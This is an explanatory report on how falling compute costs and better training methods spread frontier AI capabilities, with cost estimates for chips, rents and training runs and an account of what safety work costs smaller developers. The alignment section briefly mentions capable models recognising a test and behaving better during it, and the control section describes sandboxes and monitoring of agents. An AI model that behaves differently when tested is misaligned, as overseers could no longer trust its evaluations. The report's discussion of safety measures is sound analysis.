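# Falling compute costs, who can build frontier AI, and the safety work of smaller developers

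## Compute costs, developers and safety work

Compute means the calculations that go into training or running an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and also the chips that perform them. It is among the largest costs of building a modern AI system, but the cost of the compute needed for any given level of ability has fallen steeply. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives two examples. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI trained in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing, and two years later a company named Mosaic said it had matched GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

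Falling compute costs allow more developers to build capable AI systems, but some of these developers may be unable or unwilling to pay for the precautions that keep those systems safe.

### Training, experiments and running a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. Language models are trained in two stages, described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. Pretraining used to take 90–99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research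 group that tracks the resources behind AI. Training models to reason and generating artificial training data can now use significant amounts too.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. They measure the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was probably the first model to take more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26. Some laws place duties on a developer once a training run passes a fixed total, known as a compute threshold.

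Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. Each answer costs very little, but a popular product produces a great many. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that roughly half of the company's 2025 compute went to inference and half to research and training. Z.ai, a Chinese developer with fewer customers, spent $183 million on compute for research and development (R&D) in the first half of 2025 and only $9 million on inference, according to figures Epoch AI took from the company's stock-market filing.

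Even the R&D budget goes mostly to something other than the model that customers see. Before the final training run, the one that produces the released model, a developer tries out ideas at small scale, generates data and trains models that it never releases. Engineers often call the preparatory experiments "derisking runs", Epoch AI notes. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies for which they could estimate both amounts:

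| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are rough. MiniMax's falls to about 12% if one leaves out its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain. The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final run's share of the computation is probably higher. Still, a headline figure for "the cost of training" a model usually leaves out most of what it cost to develop.

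### From the price of a chip to the cost of an ability

Two separate quantities decide what an ability costs. One is how many FLOP a dollar buys, which depends on the price of a chip or its hourly rent. This is price-performance. The other is how many FLOP the developer needs to reach the ability, which depends on the training method and the data. A method that needs fewer has higher algorithmic efficiency. Put together:

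cost of an ability = FLOP needed to reach it ÷ FLOP per dollar

Denain and Wu's formula for converting FLOP into dollars uses the H800 as its reference chip. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. No training run keeps a chip fully busy, so they assume that pretraining achieves 15–35% of the top speed. At 25%, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP.

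Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4 × 10^24 FLOP as the size of the run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. A run of that size would need some 4.5 million chip-hours, or 2,000 chips for about three months. At $2 an hour, the rent would come to $9 million. This only illustrates the formula, since DeepSeek's real bill depended on its own chips and methods. If the rent rises to $3 an hour, the same run costs $13.5 million. If researchers then find a method that needs half the FLOP, the cost drops to $6.7 million, which is less than the original $9 million despite the higher rent.

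The two quantities can move in opposite directions, as they did during most of 2026, when rents for a given chip rose while methods kept improving. The claim that "compute is getting cheaper" is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to the price of a chip, an hour of chip time, a FLOP or a given AI capability. Developers also face different prices. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. MiniMax rents all of its hardware. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips, so a jump in rents affects them less directly.

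Researchers who compare training runs from different years often adjust each run's compute for better methods and call the result effective compute. If a new method needs half the FLOP to reach the same performance, a run that uses it has twice as much effective compute as actual compute. The adjustment relies on an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, so any error in that estimate carries over to the effective compute figure.

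The whole argument assumes that compute is one of the main factors in what a model can do, an assumption Pilz and colleagues state openly. Large training runs are also difficult to engineer, and they need skilled people and suitable data. A developer with enough money for chips but without those people and data will not get a strong model.

### Three kinds of developer

Pilz and colleagues sort developers by how much they can spend on compute, and the resulting three groups are a good starting point.

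The leading developers spend the most and release the most capable models. Epoch AI tracks five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Measured in the equivalent number of H100 chips, OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, had about 615,000. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic has grown faster. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

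Second-tier companies have a lot of money but perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) are current examples. According to the estimate in Epoch AI's essay, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. Many companies in this tier, especially the Chinese ones, publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Pilz and colleagues describe their middle group as developers that do not try to advance the frontier. That description fits a bank building an in-house tool better than it fits MiniMax or Z.ai, which compete to release models close to the leaders' best.

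The last group, which has little compute, consists of university laboratories, non-profits, small collaborations and individuals. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has more compute than most of the group. Epoch AI reports that the institute's open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Most groups at this level download and adapt an open-weight model or pay for access to a leader's model, and never pretrain a large model themselves. Some use distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Larger companies do this too.

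The word "small" can therefore mislead, because it covers developers with very different resources. At rents of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour, the range that Denain and Wu assume, MiniMax's $141 million would keep between 5,400 and 10,700 chips running continuously for a year, and Z.ai's $216 million would pay for 8,200 to 16,400. Both companies are small compared with OpenAI but far larger than a university group that shares a handful of chips. It makes little sense to expect the same safety work from these companies as from a university group, or to excuse them on the same grounds.

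### Kinds of safety work

Safety work includes alignment research, control and monitoring, tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse, and the security of model weights. Leading companies commonly set out their plans for this work in a frontier safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, defines such a policy as a protocol for keeping the risks of building and releasing advanced models at an acceptable level.

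Alignment research aims to give a model goals that lead it to behave as its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Much of this research needs neither a large model nor much compute. A doctoral student can study how a model represents facts internally, or why it flatters its users, on an open-weight model that fits on a single chip. But some troubling behaviour, such as recognising a test and behaving better during it, may appear only in capable models, and a finding from a small model may not carry over to a large one. A developer also has to apply any method that comes out of this research while training its own model, whatever the model's size.

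Control limits the harm a model could do if alignment has failed. Developers confine models to sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), restrict their permissions and monitor what they do. Because nobody can yet confirm that a model is aligned, companies combine alignment and control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further protections after public release.

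Researchers can test control methods cheaply by using a modest model in place of a dangerous one, but the cost of operating those methods grows with the amount of activity they monitor. Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's disclosures. A second system reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to a human reviewer. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI put the overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20% of compute. A company with fewer agents has less to monitor, so it should spend less on monitoring, though perhaps not a smaller percentage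 of its compute.

Evaluations for dangerous abilities test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or design a biological weapon, or whether it could escape human control. The tester must use the actual model, since a weaker substitute may lack the ability. Running the tests takes far less compute than training did, but designing them takes specialists. Even models trained with little compute may need testing. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they point to AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of GPT-3's total. Similar biological tools could help someone make weapons.

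To prevent misuse, developers train models to refuse certain requests and run classifiers, smaller models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. Screening adds some compute to each request. Misuse is harder to prevent with open-weight models, because a person who downloads the weights can leave out the classifier and train the model to stop refusing.

Weight security keeps thieves from copying the model. It requires specialist staff and locked-down systems but hardly any extra compute. It no longer serves a purpose once the developer publishes the weights.

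Anthropic has argued that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. According to IT之家, it made this argument when disclosing that about 6% of its R&D compute went to safety research in one week of July 2026, so it had an obvious reason to play down the number. The claim is still plausible for research, though not for safety work as a whole. The 6% excludes compute for safety classifiers and for any research that improves both safety and capabilities.

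### Who gains, and who does the safety work

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economist's model of a leading laboratory that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. Using more chips for safety therefore leaves fewer for at least one of the other two. A smaller developer faces the same tradeoff with far fewer chips.

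Cheaper compute lets more developers afford to build a model with a given ability (the access effect). It also lets every developer, including leaders, build a better model on the same budget (the performance effect). It is not obvious which effect matters more for competition.

The second question is what happens to safety work when more developers can build capable systems. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, expect dangerous abilities to appear first at the largest developers and to spread later, even if those developers restrict access to their models. The worst case is a model that nobody can control. A careful leader might recognise the danger and never release it, but falling costs would eventually let someone less careful build another. So it matters whether later developers do less alignment and control research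 than the leaders, and if so, why. They may lack the money, fear losing ground to rivals, or have no legal obligation to do it. Or they may have other priorities, in which case free compute would do little to change what they work on.

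## What a dollar of computing buys in chips and cloud rental

A developer can buy chips or rent them by the hour from a cloud company. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on new chips bought about two and a half times as much computing speed as at the start of 2023. Rents fell over most of the same period. But between October 2025 and March 2026, the rent for Nvidia's H100, an older chip, rose by almost 40%, even though compute was still getting cheaper for companies that bought the newest chips.

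### How to measure price-performance

For a single chip, price-performance is speed divided by price. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so Epoch AI compares their speeds by multiplying peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second. At the 2025 price Epoch AI uses, $26,000, each dollar bought about 6.1 × 10^11 bit-operations per second.

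Its 2026 study applies the same idea to the whole market, one quarter at a time:

performance per dollar = combined speed of all chips sold ÷ total spent on them

One study tracks the average performance per dollar of 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon, adjusting prices for inflation and giving more weight to chips that buyers spend more on. The average rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar at the start of 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) repeats an older estimate of about 2.5 years.

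The growth was uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024 it ran at only 6% a year, because most of the money went to the H100 and its close relative the H200, and their price barely fell. Then Nvidia's Blackwell generation arrived, and performance per dollar began to roughly double each year. The shares of spending in this table follow from Epoch AI's sales data:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Share of spending, second quarter of 2024 | Share of spending, fourth quarter of 2025 |
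|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.3 | 10% | 0% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 0.9–1.0 | 70% | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.8 | 0% | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell) | 2.3 | 0% | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.2–4.4 | under 1% | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | 0% | 3% |
| Others | 1.6–2.4 | 19% | 15% |

New chips cost more than old ones, but their speed has grown faster than their price. After adjusting for inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, and it is about 200 times as fast.

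Some developers got less than the average performance per dollar. Nvidia designed the H20, a slowed-down chip, for China to comply with American export rules, and it offered a third of the H100's performance per dollar. A Chinese company that had to rely on the H20 missed most of the improvement, at least by this measure of peak speed.

### What the average leaves out

The study's prices cover only the chip, as a card or module. A working cluster also needs servers, networking equipment, a building and electricity. A company that rents also pays the cloud provider's profit margin. The speeds come from specification sheets, and actual speeds depend on software, memory and the connections between chips. The study counts chips when companies sell them, which may be months before anyone switches them on.

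Google's and Amazon's chips look so much cheaper than Nvidia's partly because the study prices them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. Google and Amazon designed these chips for their own data centres and for rental, whereas Nvidia sells to outside customers at prices that include a large profit. An outside developer who rents a TPU from Google also pays Google's margin, which the study does not count. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method makes these chips look cheaper. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun to sell TPUs directly, but the data do not yet include those sales.

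The series stops at the end of 2025, just before a shortage of memory chips made servers more expensive. A Chinese news report from mid-2026, *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏* (潘), quotes a cloud company executive who said a rack of GB300 chips cost 10–15% more than normal. A full rack of 72 cost about $5 million. On its own, that increase would cut a year's gain from 49% to 30–35%. Buyers of new chips probably still got more for their money in 2026 than the year before, but by less than the earlier trend would suggest.

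### Rents from 2023 to December 2026

Most developers rent. They go either to one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google (the hyperscalers), or to a neocloud, a newer company that specialises in renting out AI chips. They can rent on demand, paying by the hour with no commitment, or sign a contract for months or years. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* appears beside a price history for the H100. Each range covers the middle half of prices per chip per hour:

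| Period | One-year contract | On demand |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | no figure |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 |
| February 2026 | $1.80–2.35 | sold out |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | sold out |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | sold out |

Until late 2025, rental prices were falling for new chips as well as old ones. TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling* reports that the B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 and $2.80 later. Many people in the industry expected H100 rental prices to keep falling as Blackwell chips became more common.

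The hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). By then renters could hardly find an H100, H200 or B200 for any contract length. When the firm looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. The April price was still about a fifth below its early 2023 level.

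Advertised prices did not reflect much of this. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index that draws on prices from across the cloud market, with extra weight for the hyperscalers, and it stayed near $2.80 from November to March. Providers tend to leave on-demand prices unchanged for long periods, so in a shortage, capacity sells out before those prices rise.

The neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand list prices by about 30% on 1 June, 潘 reports, and Amazon raised its list price for reserved blocks of chips by about 20% from 1 July. By that time rents for older Nvidia chips had levelled off, after rising more than 20% in a year. Prices had also become erratic. An executive at one AI developer described them doubling within a month or two and then falling back over two weeks.

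Supply stayed short into the autumn. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a September review of cloud providers, that the supply of chips "has gone to zero". In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that actual H100 deals at neoclouds averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Neither figure continues the one-year contract series, so they cannot show how far contract rents had risen since April. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes start-ups that had always rented chips but were now buying them because they struggled to rent enough.

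Within weeks there were signs of a surplus. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. In early December, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who described start-ups quietly reselling capacity. Drawing on this reporting, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) adds that rents on some long leases had fallen by 30–40% in a few weeks and that server makers were cutting prices to clear stock. One of the resellers was a well-known start-up with tens of millions of dollars a month in revenue, so financial distress does not explain all of the sales.

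The evidence is too limited to establish a market-wide drop of 30–40%, which would erase the previous winter's entire rise. It comes mostly from brokers, who see only the deals they handle, and it covers a few weeks.

### Why the rent of an old chip can rise

An H100 delivers less than half as much speed per dollar of purchase price as a GB300. Yet the H100's rental price rose while companies were installing GB300s in large numbers, because rental prices depend on which other chips a customer could rent that day.

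Suppose a new chip does 2.5 times the work of an H100 and rents for $4 an hour. As long as the new chip is available, a customer whose program gets the full speedup would pay at most $1.60 an hour for an H100. This is why people expected Blackwell chips to lower H100 rents. But SemiAnalysis found that in early 2026 customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Customers who needed chips in March therefore had to bid against each other for old ones.

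Demand was rising quickly, largely because companies had begun to use AI agents, which run for long periods and use far more computing than a chatbot. The memory shortage held back supply. Contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four times their level of a year before for one and five times for the other. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. AI laboratories also renewed their leases on old H100s, in some cases until 2028 or at the rent they had agreed two or three years earlier, so those chips never came back on the market.

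SemiAnalysis notes that the largest models run best on big Blackwell systems, but that an older H100 can still be the best value for training.

This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding, which measures how much speed a buyer gets per dollar of new hardware. Rent is what a customer pays now for an hour of use. When chips are scarce, the rent on an old chip doesn't fall in step with the cost of computing on new hardware, and the chip's owner keeps the difference.

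### The rent for one training run

The effect on a developer's bill is easy to work out. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs

989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per hour

A training run of 10^25 FLOP, a little below the likely size of GPT-4's, takes about 7 million chip-hours. Renting the chips costs about $12 million at $1.70 an hour and $16.5 million at $2.35, a difference of $4.5 million for the same work on the same chips.

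The 40% figure is optimistic and is above the range that Denain and Wu assume. At 25%, the run needs 11.2 million chip-hours and costs $19 million at the lower rent or $26 million at the higher one. A team that cannot keep its chips busy can lose more money from that than from the whole rise in rents that winter.

These sums cover only the final training run, and they hold only if the developer can rent exactly the hours it wants, which smaller developers often cannot do.

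### Terms for large and small buyers

At 40% of top speed, finishing the run in three months takes about 3,250 H100s. The $2.35 rent applies to a one-year contract, so a developer with no use for the chips in the other nine months would still owe about $67 million for a run that should cost $16.5 million. It could instead rent 800 chips for the full year and pay only for what it uses, but the model would then arrive nine months later, which is a long delay in this field.

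The prices in the SemiAnalysis survey also assume that the customer pays about 25% in advance. For 3,250 chips, that is nearly $17 million before training starts, more than the run itself should cost. During the shortage, the neocloud CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*, a news summary by gmays. Renting 3,250 chips for three years at $2.35 an hour each would commit a customer to about $200 million.

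The largest developers sign for longer still and pay less per hour. Data-centre companies often quote these deals by the electrical power the chips draw. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared such prices using companies' own disclosures and some arithmetic on their filings:

| Length of commitment | Price per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months | about $40 million |
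| Three years | over $20 million |
| Five years | $9.7–18.7 million |

Customers on five-year contracts pay between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price. Contract length does not explain the entire gap, because the contracts also differ in date and hardware.

A five-year customer also needs to be creditworthy. SemiAnalysis explains that a cloud company can borrow from a bank against a long contract to build the cluster, and that it gets better terms when the customer's credit is good. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the lease and passes the computing on to an AI laboratory, so that the deal is backed by the hyperscaler's credit rating. These contracts run to 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips, and the laboratory often has a say in the cluster's design. Smaller laboratories and AI start-ups mostly sign for one to three years. During the shortage,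 some of them agreed to four years or more and paid over 20% in advance, which had been unusual for contracts that long.

Developers that need only a few chips have an easier time. In July 2026, IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s for about $1.40 an hour on online marketplaces and small clouds, and for about $12 on demand from hyperscalers. A university group that needs eight H100s for two weeks would pay about $3,800 at the lowest price and $32,000 at the highest. It can shop around and wait for spare capacity. Rising rents are an annoyance, but they do not determine whether the project goes ahead.

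Pretraining a large model, by contrast, requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over very fast connections, so scattered groups of eight cheap chips are no substitute. In early December, EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reported Elon Musk's claim that rents were rising sharply for large clusters with fast links and falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips without them. The investor Gavin Baker added that companies looking for 1,024 chips or more could not find enough, even when they offered more than the November price. Both men have an interest in high prices, since Musk's SpaceX rents out large clusters and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia. Their account is also hard to reconcile with the reports of long leases falling by 30–40%, unless those leases were mainly for smaller or slower clusters. If Musk and Baker are right,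 cheaper rental in late 2026 helps a team that adapts an existing model much more than one that wants to pretrain its own. With 1,024 H100s, the 10^25 FLOP run would take more than nine months.

Falling rental prices also hurt developers that committed early. A start-up that signed a three-year contract in the spring must keep paying the spring price, and if it resells spare hours at a discount, it recovers only part of what it paid for them. The university group with its eight chips pays the new, lower price.

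## How better training methods reduce the compute a model needs

While the price of a FLOP rose and fell, researchers kept finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer FLOP. By mid-range estimates, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP to reach one year takes between a third and a sixth as many the next year. Developers with little compute probably save less, at least when they train a model from scratch.

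Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the saving with a curve of ability against training compute. A better method shifts the whole curve to the left, so developers need less compute to reach a given ability (the access effect) and get more ability from the same compute (the performance effect).

### Where the savings come from

An ordinary language model, called a dense model, uses every parameter to process every token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. A mixture-of-experts model, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, contains many smaller "expert" networks and sends each token to only a few of them. A model of this kind that has 100 billion parameters but uses 10 billion for each token needs about a tenth of the calculations of a dense model of the same size. It also performs somewhat worse than that dense model,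 so the reduction in compute for equal performance is smaller. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that reduction at about twofold, based on earlier research. The developer still needs enough memory for all 100 billion parameters.

Better data reduces the compute a model needs because training on a page of spam takes as many FLOP as training on a page of a textbook. In 2019, a typical public dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, public datasets drew on the whole internet, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes and datasets from different years and tested the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19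 FLOP of training compute, the data improvements from 2019 to 2025 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and improvements to the models themselves reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

Reinforcement learning works especially well on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programs that come with tests. By practising on them, a model learns to reason at length before it answers, and can then solve problems that would otherwise have required a much larger pretraining run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by two Epoch AI researchers that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models offset some of that saving by using more compute at inference, because they write far more text per answer. Still, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows the best score on its index of ability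 growing almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, a change that began around the time reasoning models appeared.

### Estimates of the yearly saving

Published estimates run from under threefold a year to sixtyfold, largely because they measure different things:

| What the estimate compares | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Compute to reach a given accuracy at predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
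| Cost of running open models at a given benchmark score | 3-fold |
| Training compute of the most capable models, adjusted for their ability | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| The same, for the models with the most efficient methods | 9-fold (range 3 to 40) |
| Compute to match an ability that another model has already reached, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of hundreds of models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell almost threefold a year. Its data end before reasoning models appeared. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the reduction was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price users pay for a given benchmark score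 fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper chips, it attributed about threefold a year to better methods.

The sixfold estimate is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single ability score, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Meta's Llama models within a generation shared a training recipe, so comparing models of different sizes gave estimates of *k*, which averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

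That result depends heavily on *k*, which is estimated from only three generations of four models each. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. The sixfold estimate is a reasonable middle value with a very wide margin of error.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. For each level of ability, the post fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or nearly sixtyfold.

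Critics objected that inefficient models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drive this result. If the first model to reach a level used far more compute than it needed, the line drops steeply once a more efficient model reaches the same level, even if methods have barely improved. The author replied in the post's comments that three ability levels without those models still had steep slopes. These slopes correspond to reductions of 16- to 26-fold a year, which a critic called reasonable, though perhaps slightly high. The lower end of the range therefore looks better supported than the claim in the post's title. Reasoning models complicate the estimate further, because a developer can match an older model with less training compute but then use more compute each time someone runs the new one.

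Catching up is the right thing to measure for a smaller company that wants to match last year's best model. But the MIRI estimate is based on the most efficient model in the world at each capability level, and most companies trying to catch up will need more compute than that.

### Algorithms and compute at the leading developers

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said the same day that better algorithms produced much of the recent improvement, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Ho and colleagues' older figures support a weaker version of the claim. The best models gained about 0.55 points of ability a year, and better methods alone would have produced about 0.3 points, a little over half.

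Kaplan also said that outsiders have usually overestimated the compute behind Claude models. Studies that rely on such estimates attribute too much progress to compute and may understate how fast methods improve.

An outside review of Anthropic supports this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. The size of the speed-up is less certain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

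Compute still matters because researchers need it to find better training methods. A run of 10^26 FLOP on rented H100s would cost about $165 million, assuming each chip runs at 40% of top speed and rents for $2.35 an hour. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than that, yet the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. Much of that went to serving customers, but a large part paid for research. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

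Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half once one counts the extra experiments Anthropic would have run to keep its faster researchers busy. Under the same formula, a developer with equally productive researchers and a tenth of the R&D compute would find improvements at about 35% of the leader's speed. The formula's exponents are assumptions, but a small developer seems unlikely to discover methods as quickly as a large one, so it mostly has to learn them from others.

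### Methods that save more in larger runs

Even a method that everyone knows may be worth more to a developer with a large budget. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but by a factor of four in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

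Gundlach and colleagues looked for this pattern in real but tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters. When they swapped individual components for older versions, they found that most of the newer ones reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together reduced compute 7.9-fold compared with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a 21.7-fold reduction. They cite similarly modest savings, about 1.7-fold for some components, from experiments that Sanderson and colleagues published in 2025 using nanoGPT, a small version of the GPT design.

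In experiments with models of different sizes, the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold reduction. A second improvement also helped mainly in larger runs. Developers used to put most of any extra compute into bigger models, until a 2022 study nicknamed Chinchilla showed that they should increase parameters and training text in equal proportion. At the 2023 scale, that reduced the compute needed by another factor of 3.7.

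Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements from 2012 to 2023 cut the compute a model needs at that budget by a factor of 3,360. The Transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of that reduction, measured on a logarithmic scale. In a run of 10^16 FLOP, the same improvements cut compute by a factor of perhaps 20, which is less than the gain from better chips over a decade.

Earlier statistical evidence pointed against this kind of scale effect, which an appendix to *Algorithmic progress in language models* judged negligible. But budgets grew as methods improved over those years, so it is hard to separate their effects by fitting data on historical models. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this and assumed that gains are the same at every scale. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are more direct, but they extrapolate from tiny models to runs many thousands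 of times larger, and the result is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have performed at that size.

This history is also of limited relevance to a small developer today, which starts with a Transformer and the Chinchilla rule anyway. The savings from the next improvements are what matter now. The component changes made since 2017 saved about the same share of compute at every size Gundlach and colleagues tried, so a small team gets the full, though modest, benefit of those changes.

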